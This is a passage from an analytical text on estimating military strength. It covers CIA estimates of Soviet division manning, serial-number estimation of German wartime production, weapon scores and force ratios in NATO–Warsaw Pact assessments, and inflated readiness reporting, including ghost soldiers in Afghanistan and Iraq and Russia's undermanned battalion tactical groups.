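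For reduced strength, the CIA had information on five of the 28 divisions and on the 31st Tank Division, which had belonged to the group before it moved to Czechoslovakia in 1968. A Soviet source indicated that the 31st had had between 50 and 75 percent of its people before it mobilised, and that the 23rd Tank Division was the same. A second source reported that the 23rd's motorised rifle regiment was at no more than two-thirds strength, with six of its nine rifle companies active. The other evidence was patchier:

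- For the 128th Guards Motorised Rifle Division, a source could say only that parts of two regiments were below strength, possibly at cadre level.
- In a training division at Berdichev, one regiment had two active rifle battalions, each about half full.
- In a training division at Dobele, most units were full, but at least one tank regiment was at cadre strength.
- In a training division at Kamyshlov, the artillery regiment was at about half strength.

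The CIA had no direct evidence on the manning of the other 23 reduced-strength divisions and relied on their resemblance to these few.

The sample also makes it hard to tell how much the firing ranges contributed. All 22 tank divisions were at reduced strength and 24 of the 31 motorised rifle divisions were cadre, so calling every tank division "reduced" and every motorised rifle division "cadre" would have matched the CIA's result for 46 of the 53. The ranges mattered most for the 18 motorised rifle divisions with 40 to 55 percent of their equipment. The CIA classed four of these as reduced strength and 14 as cadre, but there was no human reporting on any of the four. The human reporting therefore supports the general picture but does not test the method where its answer differs from the simpler rule.

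Even for the divisions in East Germany, the CIA largely inferred full manning. It argued that they had to be able to meet a NATO attack immediately and had no Soviet reservists nearby to call up. Two sources reported that their regiment there was full in 1964, but another said a maintenance battalion lacked two of its nine platoons in 1969.

In its 1982 memorandum, the CIA sorted 210 Soviet divisions into six manning levels and put all the training divisions at 25 to 40 percent, whereas the 1972 report had put them at one-half to two-thirds. Three of the six divisions behind the reduced-strength estimate were training divisions. The later figure is also an estimate, and manning could have changed in ten years, so the difference does not prove that the earlier figure was wrong.

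### The 26 reinforcement divisions

The 1972 study assessed the 26 tank and motorised rifle divisions that the Soviet Union would probably send from its western districts to reinforce an attack on central Europe.

| Military district | Combat strength | Reduced strength | Cadre strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Belorussian | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Carpathian | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 1 | 17 | 8 |

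At full strength, these 14 tank and 12 motorised rifle divisions would have 245,000 people. The CIA's manning ranges imply about 94,000 to 149,000 in peacetime, or 38 to 61 percent of full strength. The extremes assume every division is at the same end of its range, which is possible because the ranges all come from the same few sources. The estimate for the eight reduced-strength divisions in the Belorussian district is especially uncertain because no human source had reported on manning in any of them.

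NATO had assumed that most East European divisions facing its central region were in Category I. The CIA concluded from documents and human sources that all 15 Polish and 12 Czechoslovak divisions would have to call up reservists, and that only the six East German divisions were fully manned. Of the 86 Warsaw Pact divisions in the area, including the Soviet ones, 34 were at or near full strength.

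The photographs could not show how well a division would fight once the reservists arrived. When the 31st Tank Division mobilised in 1968, it filled up within 36 hours, and reservists made up about half of one of its motorised rifle regiments. Some were as old as 42, and some had gone 21 years without military training. According to a source from the division, they needed one to two months to become good soldiers. The CIA expected such divisions to be much less effective at first than full-strength ones, and cadre divisions to be less effective still.

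### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Serial numbers on captured equipment can reveal how much an enemy has produced without anyone seeing a factory. Suppose a country numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its opponent captures five at random, numbered 9, 22, 34, 47 and 60. The country must have built at least 60 tanks, and probably more, because the opponent is unlikely to have captured the newest one.

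For a sample of k tanks with highest number M, the usual estimate of the total N is

N ≈ M(1 + 1/k) − 1.

Here the formula gives 60 × 1.2 − 1 = 71. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) calls it the best linear unbiased estimator, "unbiased" meaning right on average over many samples.

The formula adds the average gap to the highest number seen. The 55 uncaptured numbers between 1 and 60 lie in five gaps, one below each captured number, so the average gap is 55/5 = 11. In a random sample, the gap above the highest number is on average as large as the others, so the estimate is 60 + 11 = 71. For k captured numbers with a highest of M, the average gap is (M − k)/k = M/k − 1, so the estimate is M + M/k − 1.

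The same result follows from the average value of the highest number, which is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With 71 tanks and a sample of five, the average is 5 × 72/6 = 60. Setting the formula equal to the highest number observed and solving for N gives the estimator.

An estimate from five captured tanks is still very uncertain. If the country had 109 tanks, all five would have numbers of 60 or below about 5 percent of the time, so a total near 100 can't be ruled out. With 20 captured tanks and the same highest number, the corresponding upper limit falls to about 70. The estimate depends only on the highest number and the sample size, but the other numbers can reveal unexpected gaps in the series.

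### The wartime estimates

Early in World War II, Allied analysts projected prewar German production forward or multiplied the German order of battle by standard tables of equipment, but neither method was reliable. The analysts also had so many contradictory reports from secret sources and interrogations that they could find support for almost any figure. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began to study markings on captured equipment, as Ruggles and Brodie (1947) recount in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*.

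The division started with tyres and then collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers. Many came from documents, including tank log books, lists of tanks in armoured units and repair depot records. The accepted Allied estimate at the time was about 40,000 German tanks built in all, but the serial numbers indicated no more than 14,000.

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the serial-number estimates of monthly production with German ministry figures and with a combined British and American intelligence estimate of August 1942.

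| Month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates were 39 percent too high for the first month, 10 percent too low for the second and 4 percent too low for the third. Conventional intelligence estimates were too high by factors of about eight, six and four and a half. The analysts made the serial-number estimates in hindsight, but by January 1945 they were quick enough to know how many Panther tanks Germany had built in November 1944.

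The analysts also used markings to estimate a production rate from just two Panthers. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred road wheels, and each tyre bore the number of the mould that shaped it. On one tank, all 48 tyres came from the same plant. Their numbers ran from 1 to 9 and each appeared at least three times, which indicated that the plant had nine moulds. On the other tank, about 20 tyres came from one manufacturer. Their highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts used the same reasoning as in the formula to estimate that the plant had about 80 moulds.

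British manufacturers told Allied analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for replacement wheels, the analysts calculated that Germany could build 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. Actual production that month was 276. They assumed that the tyre plants were working at capacity and that the tank factories were using the wheels as fast as they arrived. Because of this estimate, the Western Allies expected to face more Panthers than before.

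### When numbering and sampling break the assumptions

The textbook formula assumes that serial numbers run consecutively from a known starting point, but German tank chassis numbers did not. Mark II tanks, for example, had numbers between 20,000 and 30,000, and a central authority had apparently given each manufacturer one or more bands within that range. When a manufacturer changed models, it skipped to the next block of 100. Applying the formula directly would have counted the unused numbers as tanks.

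The analysts found the gaps in the serial numbers by looking at the last two digits. If manufacturers had used every number in each block of 100, each quarter of the block would have contained about 25 percent of the sample. For Mark II tanks, the first quarter contained 42 percent and the last only 10 percent. Assuming the first 25 numbers were always used, an average block contained about 60 tanks (25/0.42) instead of 100. Gearboxes were easier to analyze because those for each type of tank were numbered in only one or two unbroken series.

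The formula also assumes that every item is equally likely to turn up. Nearly 60 percent of the tyres in the first sample came from aircraft, many of them shot down over Britain, although aircraft tyres made up only 15 percent of German production. The analysts had to separate the aircraft tyres from truck tyres before using the sample to compare manufacturers. Similarly, if five tanks captured from one unit came from the same delivery, they provide less information than five captured in different places. New tanks also take time to reach the front, so the highest captured serial number lags behind current production.

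Poor collection caused the largest errors in the tank work. Field teams neglected assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis), and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". Estimates of assault gun production were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943. Estimates based on markings on the guns themselves had been at the right level, but the analysts did not adopt them.

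Analysts can also underestimate the total when some items are numbered in a separate series. The first report on V-2 rockets estimated that Germany had built at least 670, when it had built 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were experimental ones that Germany had numbered separately and used up in tests. The next four estimates were at most 17 percent off, and two of them were exactly right.

The analysts made the opposite mistake with V-1 flying bombs and overestimated production. From the serial numbers on components, they estimated that Germany made 18,000 in June and July 1944. It probably finished no more than 6,000, because it lacked the sheet metal to assemble them. The component estimates agreed with one another but not with the number of bombs Germany was launching, and nobody could explain the difference until after the war.

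Analysts also need dates to estimate monthly production, since a serial number alone indicates only how many items the factory had made up to that point. German chassis markings gave at most the year, so the analysts worked out the month from inspection dates on components. Even an accurate production figure does not give the number of usable tanks, because it includes tanks the army has already lost.

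Germany numbered its equipment to trace defects and match spare parts to vehicles. From 1940 it replaced the names of tank manufacturers with three-letter codes for security, but it kept the serial numbers. An army can prevent others from estimating its production from serial numbers by giving each tank a random number from a much longer list, but it then has to look up each tank to find its batch and the parts that fit.

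## Weighted scores and force ratios as predictors of battle

An analyst who knows how many tanks, guns and helicopters two armies have still needs a way to compare different mixes of weapons. The usual method is to give every weapon a score, add up each side's scores and divide one total by the other. Military planners have long used the result, called a force ratio, to judge whether an attack would succeed.

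### Turning a mixed inventory into one number

The crudest comparison is a "bean count", which treats all weapons of one kind as equal. Hogg (1993), in *Correlation of Forces*, compares ten modern American M1A1 tanks with ten Russian T-34s, a Second World War design, and gets a ratio of 1 to 1.

A firepower index replaces the count with a measure of killing power. Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and military historian, calculated his index from weapon characteristics such as range, rate of fire, accuracy and reliability. He then divided the result by a factor for how widely troops of the period spread out, because dispersed soldiers are harder to hit.

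The U.S. Army's analysis agency developed another method in the early 1970s, according to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017). The method scores a weapon's quality separately from the importance of its category. A weapon effectiveness index compares a weapon with others of the same kind on firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The M60A1 tank is the standard at 1.00, and the newer M1A1 scores 1.34. A category weight represents how much that kind of weapon contributes to a unit's mission. For a defence of Europe, tanks had a weight of 94 and rifles 3.7. The Army set the weights by pooling military experts' opinions.

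The score of a unit is

S = Σ nᵢ × eᵢ × wᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of weapons of type i, eᵢ is their effectiveness index and wᵢ is the weight of their category.

In *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Lussier (1988) applied this formula to an illustrative American division. The adjusted number in the table is the sum of n × e over a category. For example, 150 M60A3 tanks at 1.11 and 150 M1s at 1.31 give 363.

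| Category | Adjusted number | Weight | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 363 | 94 | 34,122 | 28% |
| Antitank weapons | 344 | 73 | 25,112 | 21% |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 71 | 16,188 | 13% |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 30 | 15,000 | 12% |
| Small arms | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 | 8% |
| Artillery | 96 | 99 | 9,504 | 8% |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 109 | 5,777 | 5% |
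| Mortars | 94 | 55 | 5,170 | 4% |
| Air defence | 24 | 56 | 1,344 | 1% |
| Total | | | 122,305 | |

The US Army's standard armoured division scores 130,458, so this division is worth 122,305 / 130,458, or 0.94 armoured division equivalents (ADEs). Analysts can convert every division in an alliance to ADEs and add up the results.

The division's rifles and machine guns contribute more points than its howitzers and rocket launchers, but only because Lussier rounded the weight for small arms from 3.7 to 4. At 3.7 they would have 9,331 points, fewer than the artillery, and the division's total would drop by only 0.6 percent.

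The formula also assumes that the last weapon of a type adds as much as the first. The division's 300 light antitank rockets, each with an effectiveness of 0.20, are together worth 4,380 points, about the same as 36 M1 tanks at 123 points each. A division could replace all of its tanks with about 2,300 more rockets and keep the same score. For this reason, Lussier warns against using the method to choose the best mix of weapons and recommends comparing only mixes that military experts already consider plausible.

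### How the weights can decide who is ahead

The table scores two invented forces, first with the Army's weights for defence and then with invented weights that favour tanks, as an analyst might choose for an attack. Side A has 100 tanks with an effectiveness of 1.0, 50 antitank launchers at 0.8 and 20 howitzers at 1.0. Side B has 50 tanks at 1.3, 100 launchers at 0.8 and 40 howitzers at 1.0.

| | Side A | Side B |
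|---|---|---|
| Adjusted tanks, launchers, howitzers | 100, 40, 20 | 65, 80, 40 |
| Score with weights 94, 73, 99 | 14,300 | 15,910 |
| Score with weights 120, 40, 80 | 15,200 | 14,200 |

Switching from the first weights to the second turns side B's 11 percent lead into a 7 percent lead for side A, even though the forces are the same. Side A has 35 more adjusted tanks, while side B has 40 more adjusted launchers and 20 more howitzers. A therefore leads whenever 35 times the tank weight is more than 40 times the launcher weight plus 20 times the howitzer weight.

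If one side has more in every category after the adjustment for quality, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. An analyst can check for this before choosing weights. When each side leads in some categories, the analyst should try several plausible sets of weights and see whether the ranking changes.

### Why experts disagreed about Europe

In the 1970s and 1980s, experts who had largely the same data on NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed about which alliance was stronger. The CBO examined this disagreement in *Assessing the NATO/Warsaw Pact Military Balance* (December 1977). Lussier's study a decade later gives a sense of how much different assumptions could change the result.

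Across all of Europe, the Pact had 230 divisions to NATO's 121 (1.9 to 1), 2.1 times as many tanks, and 2.3 times as many artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers. These figures left out France and Spain. NATO was slightly ahead, with 2,385,000 soldiers to 2,292,000, in a count that included both countries but covered only active ground troops and, for the Pact, only those meant for central Europe.

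For a war in central Europe, Lussier counted 121 Pact divisions and 72 NATO divisions, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Converted to armored division equivalents (ADEs), they came to 75 and 49, or about 1.5 to 1. NATO's divisions were larger and generally had better weapons, but the conversion lowered the ratio by only about 9 percent. The conversion made a bigger difference for individual countries. France's 15 divisions made up about a fifth of NATO's divisions but only 8 percent of its ADEs.

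Assumptions about who would fight and how soon had a much larger effect. Lussier calculated the ratio in three cases for each of the 90 days after the Pact began to mobilise.

| | Favourable to NATO | Middle | Unfavourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO starts to mobilise | At once | 4 days later | 7 days later |
| France fights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia fight | No | Yes | Yes |
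| Last Soviet divisions ready | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 25 |
| Pact-to-NATO ratio in ADEs | Below 1.0 for 40 days, never above 1.3 | Peak of about 1.9, then 1.2, later about 1.6 | Above 3.7 at first, always above 1.7 |

The highest ratio in the favourable case is lower than the lowest ratio in the unfavourable one. All three cases use the same weapon scores, so two experts could agree on every tank and its score and still reach opposite conclusions. The range for the last Soviet divisions reflects real uncertainty, since published estimates of how long the least ready ones would need ranged from just over two weeks to four months.

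The ADE totals also leave out aircraft. Ten days after mobilisation, NATO would have 1.1 times as many combat aircraft in the region as the Pact. A scoring model for aircraft raised this to 1.5, and to 1.9 without the Pact's interceptors, which would probably stay behind to defend their own territory. Analysts who converted air power into divisions got very different results:

- William Kaufmann valued NATO's tactical aircraft at two and two-thirds ADEs, which would lower the Pact's advantage from 1.53 to about 1.45.
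- Barry Posen argued that in five weeks NATO aircraft could destroy nine Pact ADEs and lose NATO only four to Pact aircraft. This would leave 66 against 45, or about 1.47.
- A Pentagon study of 1979 concluded that NATO aircraft could destroy up to 17 ADEs in 30 days. Without any NATO losses, that would leave 58 against 49, or about 1.2.

Congress also ordered a review by a study group under the General Accounting Office (GAO), its auditor. The group held two workshops in April 1988, one on the American view of the balance and one on the Soviet view. GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988) reports that the experts thought NATO was well placed to deter an attack and had better conventional forces than a decade earlier. They generally thought the Pact might not have a substantial troop advantage if it attacked after a short preparation, because it had too few forces stationed far enough forward.

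GAO's *U.S. and Soviet Perspectives of the Conventional Force Balance* (1988) reports one participant's estimate that replacing all American military equipment would cost $2.6 trillion, while buying American equivalents of the Soviet Union's combat equipment would cost $2.2 trillion. Weighting equipment by price puts the United States ahead, even though the Soviet Union had far more tanks. But aircraft made up $1.2 trillion of the American total, and a high price may only mean that the buyer preferred expensive weapons. The same participant wanted to move money from aircraft to ground forces.

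Several participants were more worried about ammunition and other supplies, which add nothing to a weapon score. They said spending on supplies had stayed low in the 1980s, although the defence budget had risen by about half in real terms. Representative Charles Bennett told the first workshop that General Bernard Rogers, NATO's former commander, expected NATO's forces to sustain conventional fighting for only ten days to two weeks. An army that buys new tanks instead of shells raises its score but may shorten the time it can fight.

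### From a ratio to a forecast

A common rule is that an attacker needs a force ratio of at least 3 to 1 at the point of attack, because the defender can fight from prepared positions. Lussier describes 3 to 1 as the minimum for confidence of success and cites Soviet writings that aimed for 4 or 5 to 1. Hogg also uses 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, but says it gives at least a 50 percent chance of success. For a hasty attack, Hogg's figure is 2.5 to 1. These are planning assumptions, and a commander who expects confidence of success from a ratio meant to give even odds will take much larger risks than intended.

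A ratio for a whole theatre of war is harder to interpret because the attacker can concentrate its forces. Suppose a defender spreads eight units of strength evenly over eight sectors and the attacker has 12, an overall ratio of 1.5. If the attacker ties down the defender in five sectors with half a unit each, it has 9.5 units left for the other three, or about 3.2 to 1 in each. With an overall ratio of 1.2, the same plan gives only 2.4 to 1, but the attacker can still reach 3.3 to 1 by concentrating on two sectors and tying down the defender in the other six. The defender can also move its forces, so the result depends on which side moves faster. Experts therefore disagreed about how large an overall advantage NATO could withstand, with most estimates between 1.2 and 2.0. Lussier's middle case falls almost entirely within that range.

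When Lussier assumed three main Pact attacks, the ratio against the American V Corps stayed at or below 1.5 except on the fourth day. The ratio against a British or West German corps in the north passed 3 soon after mobilisation began. Lussier also ran a model by Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution that simulates losses and territory given up in a battle. In this model, the American corps lost no ground, while the northern corps had to retreat a long way. Lussier found the agreement between the two methods reassuring. But both methods started with the same forces in the same places, so their agreement is weak evidence that the Pact would have broken through in the north.

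Planning ratios can also stay in use after research has challenged them. In 2013 and 2014 the American military removed rules on the density of troops needed against insurgents from its counterinsurgency manuals. According to the Dupuy Institute, the rules remained in its doctrine for staff planning.

### Testing scores against past battles

In *Numbers, Predictions and War* (1979), Dupuy tested how well weapon scores matched the results of past battles, starting with engagements between German and Western Allied forces in Italy in 1943–44. He adjusted each side's score for circumstances such as terrain, weather and defensive positions, and compared the two totals. He then scored each battle's result by whether each side had accomplished its mission, how much ground it had gained or lost, and how many casualties it had suffered.

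German units tended to do better than predicted from their weapons and circumstances. Dupuy measured this with a combat effectiveness value, the ratio of the actual result to the predicted one. If the adjusted scores give an attacker an advantage of 1.5 to 1, but the battle goes as if it had been 1.2 to 1, the attacker's relative combat effectiveness is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, and the defender's is 1.25. Dupuy put the average German advantage over the Western Allies at roughly 20 percent.

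If an analyst calculates this value from a battle and then adds it to the model, the model will reproduce that battle's result. This doesn't explain the result, because the value could reflect an error in a weapon score or a terrain factor as easily as leadership and training. To test the value, the analyst has to calculate it from one set of battles and use it to predict others. Even if those predictions are accurate, the value may not hold for an army that has since lost its experienced soldiers.

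In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle tested the broader claim that the side with more resources wins. He compared the winners of twentieth-century wars with standard measures of material strength, including economic output, population, military spending and the number of soldiers. At best, these measures predicted the winner slightly more often than a coin toss would.

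Biddle argued that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has. He wrote that since about 1918, firepower has been so deadly that troops can survive only by using what he called the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups while artillery or machine guns force the defenders to stay under cover. Defenders hide their positions, arrange them in depth and keep reserves. An army that does this badly is exposed to the full effect of its opponent's weapons, and having more soldiers mostly gives the opponent more targets.

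Biddle examined three cases in detail. In March 1918 German attackers broke through British lines in France, although trench warfare supposedly favoured the defender and the Germans had few tanks. In July 1944 British forces attacked near Caen in Normandy with large advantages in tanks, artillery and aircraft, but deep German defences stopped them. In the 1991 Gulf War an American-led coalition defeated Iraq with very few losses. Biddle varied both sides' technology and skill in a computer simulation of one of that war's tank battles, and concluded that the lopsided result required both advanced American weapons and serious Iraqi mistakes.

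Three battles are too few to establish how often skill outweighs numbers, particularly since Biddle chose them as hard cases for the competing theories. His comparison of whole wars covers many more cases, but it includes only wars that were fought. Governments seldom start wars they clearly expect to lose, and weaker states often give in without fighting, so the wars that occur are disproportionately ones in which material strength did not make the result obvious. A weak correlation between material strength and victory in those wars is compatible with resources strongly affecting which wars occur.

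Another reply is that skill itself depends on resources. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Michael Beckley, 2010) found that economically developed countries fought more effectively, and that development accounted for much of what other scholars had attributed to democracy or culture. Rich countries can afford more training and have more educated recruits. If Beckley is right, an analyst can predict part of an army's skill from its country's economy, though not from the number of its tanks. Biddle himself expected numbers and technology to matter when both armies use the modern system well.

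His theory is also hard to use before a battle. An analyst can count tanks from photographs, but has to judge from exercises, doctrine and earlier campaigns whether troops will disperse and coordinate under fire. A fair test would require the analyst to write down that judgement beforehand, because after the battle it is easy to infer from the defeat that the loser employed its forces badly.

### What scores remain useful for

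Scores work best for comparing small changes to the same force, because many errors affect the options being compared alike. Lussier compared two ways for the United States to strengthen NATO. Buying more modern tanks, helicopters and other ground weapons would cost up to $48.4 billion through 2008, and adding one division would cost $41.2 billion. Either option would lower the Warsaw Pact's overall advantage by about 2 percent. If the scores for Soviet weapons were all 10 percent too high, the two options would still have the same relative effect. An error in the score for the new American tank would distort the comparison, because only one option depends on it.

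The overall ratio also gives an improvement the same value wherever it occurs. Both of these options would strengthen American forces, but the weakest sectors were in the north, which other countries' troops defended. Lussier therefore calculated ratios for individual corps as well. Another option was to dig ditches and plant trees on steep slopes along the border between the two German states. These obstacles have no weapon score, so Lussier estimated how long they would delay an attack and recalculated how many NATO troops could arrive in that time. She found that the obstacles might lower the ratio ten days after mobilisation by as much as 20 percent, at a cost of $700 million to $5 billion.

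## Strength returns and readiness reports against audits and combat

An analyst can score a division's tanks only if someone has counted how many run and have crews. Usually the division's own commander does this and sends regular returns of people and equipment up the chain of command, often with a readiness grade. These returns are far more detailed than a published list of divisions, but the careers, and sometimes the incomes, of the officers who write them depend on the figures.

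### How a unit gets its readiness rating

A readiness rating combines measures of personnel, equipment and training. The U.S. Army's long-standing system grades the amount of equipment separately from its condition, so a unit gets four grades, each from 1 (the best) to 4. The overall grade is normally the worst of the four. A battalion with all its tanks and nearly all its people but little recent training therefore gets a poor overall grade, whereas an average would hide the weakness.

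The commander's judgement matters most for training, which is hard to count, but even the personnel grade requires decisions. Suppose a battalion should have 600 people, has 540 on its books and could deploy 480 of them tomorrow. If the top grade starts at 90 percent and the next at 80, the battalion earns the top grade on the people it has and the second on the people it could send. Someone has to decide whether a soldier with a bad knee belongs among the 480. An American commander can also raise or lower the overall grade, giving reasons, and can use this power to mark down a unit that has good percentages but has just lost its best officers, or to cover up a problem.

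A good rating helps the commander who reports it and spares the headquarters above awkward questions. The reward is more direct when funding depends on headcount. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, points out that inflated troop numbers in Afghanistan brought units extra funding, equipment and support staff. A commander who wants replacements, however, has an incentive to understate the unit's strength.

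### Afghan soldiers on the payroll

The United States paid most of the salaries of the Afghan army and police. Commanders could list soldiers who did not exist, usually called "ghost soldiers", and pocket their pay.

In 2015 the American Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) warned that neither the United States nor the Afghan government truly knew how many soldiers and police were available for duty. Part of the problem, Stars and Stripes (2015) reported, was that the personnel system could not separate active from inactive people or track them by position and identification number. The Afghan defence ministry therefore added up daily attendance records by hand and sent the total to the American command each month. Some personnel could not produce identity cards, and others had no personnel records. A SIGAR spokesman added that it mattered which soldiers were absent,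 since a unit might be missing its captain or its medic.

Estimates of the combined strength of the army and police differed enormously.

| Date | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 319,595 | Official figure, without civilians |
| 2016 | About 120,000 | An Afghan official's account of the best internal estimate |
| May 2019 | 272,465 | People enrolled and accounted for in a new pay system |
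| Goal in 2019 | 352,000 | Planned strength |

SIGAR compared the two figures from 2016 in a letter that also discussed Helmand, a southern province with heavy fighting. About 26,000 soldiers and police were assigned there on paper. The province's new police chief said 40 to 50 percent of them were ghosts, which would have left 13,000 to 15,600 real people.

The Afghan Personnel and Pay System was supposed to keep "ghost soldiers" out of the count by including only people whose existence the authorities had confirmed with biometric data such as fingerprints. *Military.com*'s *Afghanistan Loses 42,000 Troops in Crackdown on 'Ghost Soldiers'* (2019) reports that the American-led coalition attributed much of the year's fall in strength to the change of method. The timing supports this, because about four-fifths of the year's decline appeared in the quarter when the method changed. TOLOnews,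 an Afghan broadcaster, put the year's fall at 41,777. According to Stars and Stripes, the new system showed 9,554 fewer people in the army and air force, and nearly 25,000 fewer police, than the previous quarter's count.

Still, not all of the 34,500 missing people were ghosts. The new total also left out real soldiers who had not yet been enrolled, and some people will have deserted or died in those months. The new total could also be too high. SIGAR investigators found that former police officers sometimes stayed on the payroll after they had resigned, been dismissed or been killed. After an audit by the DOD Inspector General, which oversees the U.S. Department of Defense, the American command that ran the system agreed to check that its records matched biometric data, and to physically inspect a sample of personnel records to verify that soldiers and officers had been entered in the system.

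The 2019 validated count is more than twice the Afghan official's 2016 estimate. The estimate may have been too low, or it may have covered only people on duty, while the pay system counted people enrolled. The German army's actual strength similarly included soldiers who were away from their units. The Afghan defence ministry's spokesman denied that the army had any ghost soldiers.

### Fictitious names in the Iraqi army

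Haider al-Abadi became prime minister of Iraq in September 2014, three months after the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities. On 30 November his office announced that it had found 50,000 fictitious names in four military units, according to Al Arabiya's *Probe uncovers 50,000 ‘ghost soldiers’* (2014). Abadi abolished the posts, which were equivalent to almost four full divisions.

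The investigators had begun with a thorough headcount when the army paid salaries. A payday headcount is a good test of whether a person exists, but a weaker one of whether that person normally turns up for work. A senior officer quoted by the news agency AFP, in a report carried by the blog Uskowi on Iran (2014), described officers who were each allowed five guards but kept two, sent the other three home and took all or part of their pay. The guards sent home were real people who could have come in on payday. LBCI's *Iraq says it found 50,000 "ghost soldiers" on payroll* (2014) likewise describes men who drew army pay without showing up and gave money to their officers.

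The Jordan Times, citing two unnamed senior officials, later reported that the government had stopped more than $47 million of improper military spending in November. Most of it was pay for soldiers who were dead or missing, or who had never existed.

The headcount does not show how many fictitious soldiers the army had in June, because some of the 50,000 names may have belonged to people who were serving then and had since fled or died. Ali (2014), an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, notes that four divisions in northern Iraq dissolved as Mosul fell on 10 June. The official statements do not name the four units that had fictitious soldiers, so it is unclear whether they were the same four divisions.

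### Missing soldiers and soldiers who did not fight

In the usual account of the defeat at Mosul, 60,000 soldiers gave way to about 1,200 fighters without significant resistance. DW's *Iraq's phantom army* (2014) repeats this account and then questions it. The defeat would be less surprising if many of the 60,000 were ghost soldiers, who existed only on paper.

Fictitious soldiers can explain only part of the fall of Mosul. Even if all 50,000 had been on the rolls there, the most extreme assumption possible, 10,000 real soldiers would have remained, more than eight times the reported number of attackers. Both starting figures are uncertain, and the attackers may have had help inside the city. But the real defenders would have been outnumbered only if almost every name on the list was false or the estimate of the attackers was far too low. Something else must have kept many of the soldiers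 who were present from fighting.

The same calculation applies to Afghanistan. In July 2021 President Joe Biden spoke of 300,000 Afghan troops facing about 75,000 Taliban insurgents. Even if half of the 300,000 had been ghost soldiers, the rest would have outnumbered the Taliban two to one. The Taliban still entered Kabul on 15 August. By then American forces had withdrawn, along with most of the contractors who kept Afghan aircraft flying, and many Afghan units had surrendered or gone home without a battle.

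An honest roll would have revealed the missing soldiers but not the unwillingness of the others to fight. Investigators can find missing people by checking fingerprints or handing out pay in person, but a soldier who will give up once supplies stop, or once the neighbouring unit has made a deal with the enemy, passes both tests. Ghost soldiers can also make the real ones less willing to fight. When half of a platoon exists only on paper, the other half has to do all the guard duty and fight without the help that headquarters believes it has. Soldiers who know that their officers are stealing also have less reason to risk their lives for them. *LBCI* therefore says the practice accelerated the Iraqi collapse, which is more defensible than saying it caused the collapse.

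### Russia's battalion tactical groups

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, officials and analysts often measured its army in battalion tactical groups, each a battalion of infantry or tanks with artillery, air defence and other support attached. The army was supposed to be able to deploy a group at short notice using only officers and contract soldiers (volunteers who had signed up for several years). Political restrictions limited the use of conscripts in a war.

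*Not Built for Purpose* (Kofman and Lee, 2022) collected the numbers of groups and contract soldiers that Russian officials had declared.

| Year | Battalion tactical groups | Contract soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66 | 384,000 |
| 2019 | 136 | 394,000 |
| 2020 | – | 405,000 |
| 2021 | 168 | – |

Each group was supposed to have 700 to 900 people, so the 102 groups added after 2016 would have needed between 71,400 and 91,800. By 2020 Russia had gained only 21,000 contract soldiers across all its armed forces, and it had missed its 2019 target of 499,200 by about 105,000. The counts of groups and contract soldiers were both public before the war. Filling all 168 groups would have taken well under half of all contract soldiers, so the counts did not prove that the groups were undermanned. But the navy, the aerospace forces and the strategic missile forces needed many of the rest, and within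 the army, elite units and technical posts got contract soldiers before the infantry did.

In Kofman and Lee's account, an ordinary brigade with 3,500 posts might have 2,500 people in peacetime. If about 30 percent were conscripts, no more than about 1,700 could deploy. The brigade had been told to produce two tactical groups, which at full strength would need 1,400 to 1,800 people in total. Many brigades could apparently fill only one.

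Captured documents and leaked rosters suggest that the army dealt with the shortage by changing its organisation table. A motorised rifle battalion previously had 461 or 539 posts, depending on its type, while the new table had about 345. Many battalions in Ukraine had only 230 to 280 soldiers. A battalion of 280 would be at 52 percent strength under the larger old table but 81 percent under the new one. An analyst who receives a manning percentage therefore also needs to know which table it refers to and when the army last changed it.

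### How the shortages affected the invasion

American officials counted between 125 and 130 tactical groups in the invasion force. Kofman and Lee put the force at about 80,000 people, excluding auxiliaries and some supporting elements, or around 600 to 650 per group. Group sizes may have ranged from 350 to 900, and some regiments did not split into tactical groups at all. The widely published count of groups was therefore a poor measure of combat power.

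The average also doesn't show which people were absent. The 138th Motorised Rifle Brigade reportedly sent two battalions with 310 and 226 people, which became tactical groups of 666 and 499. More than half of each group was attached artillery, engineers and other support, which cannot clear buildings or hold woodland.

A small shortage of soldiers had a large effect on the infantry squads. The new squad had seven soldiers, and three of them operated its armoured vehicle, which left four to fight on foot. A squad missing two of those four was short 29 percent of its people but half of its foot soldiers. Some vehicles went into battle with only their crews. The army had still brought most of the vehicles, so there were too few infantry to protect them from Ukrainian anti-tank teams. Kofman and Lee think the infantry shortage probably also accounts for many of the vehicles that Russian soldiers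 abandoned early in the invasion.

Units had relied on conscripts to drive supply trucks. When the army went to war without most of its conscripts, a shortage of drivers made its supply problems worse. It also had few people to replace casualties. According to another article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Russia had not developed a system for replacing losses in such a small force.

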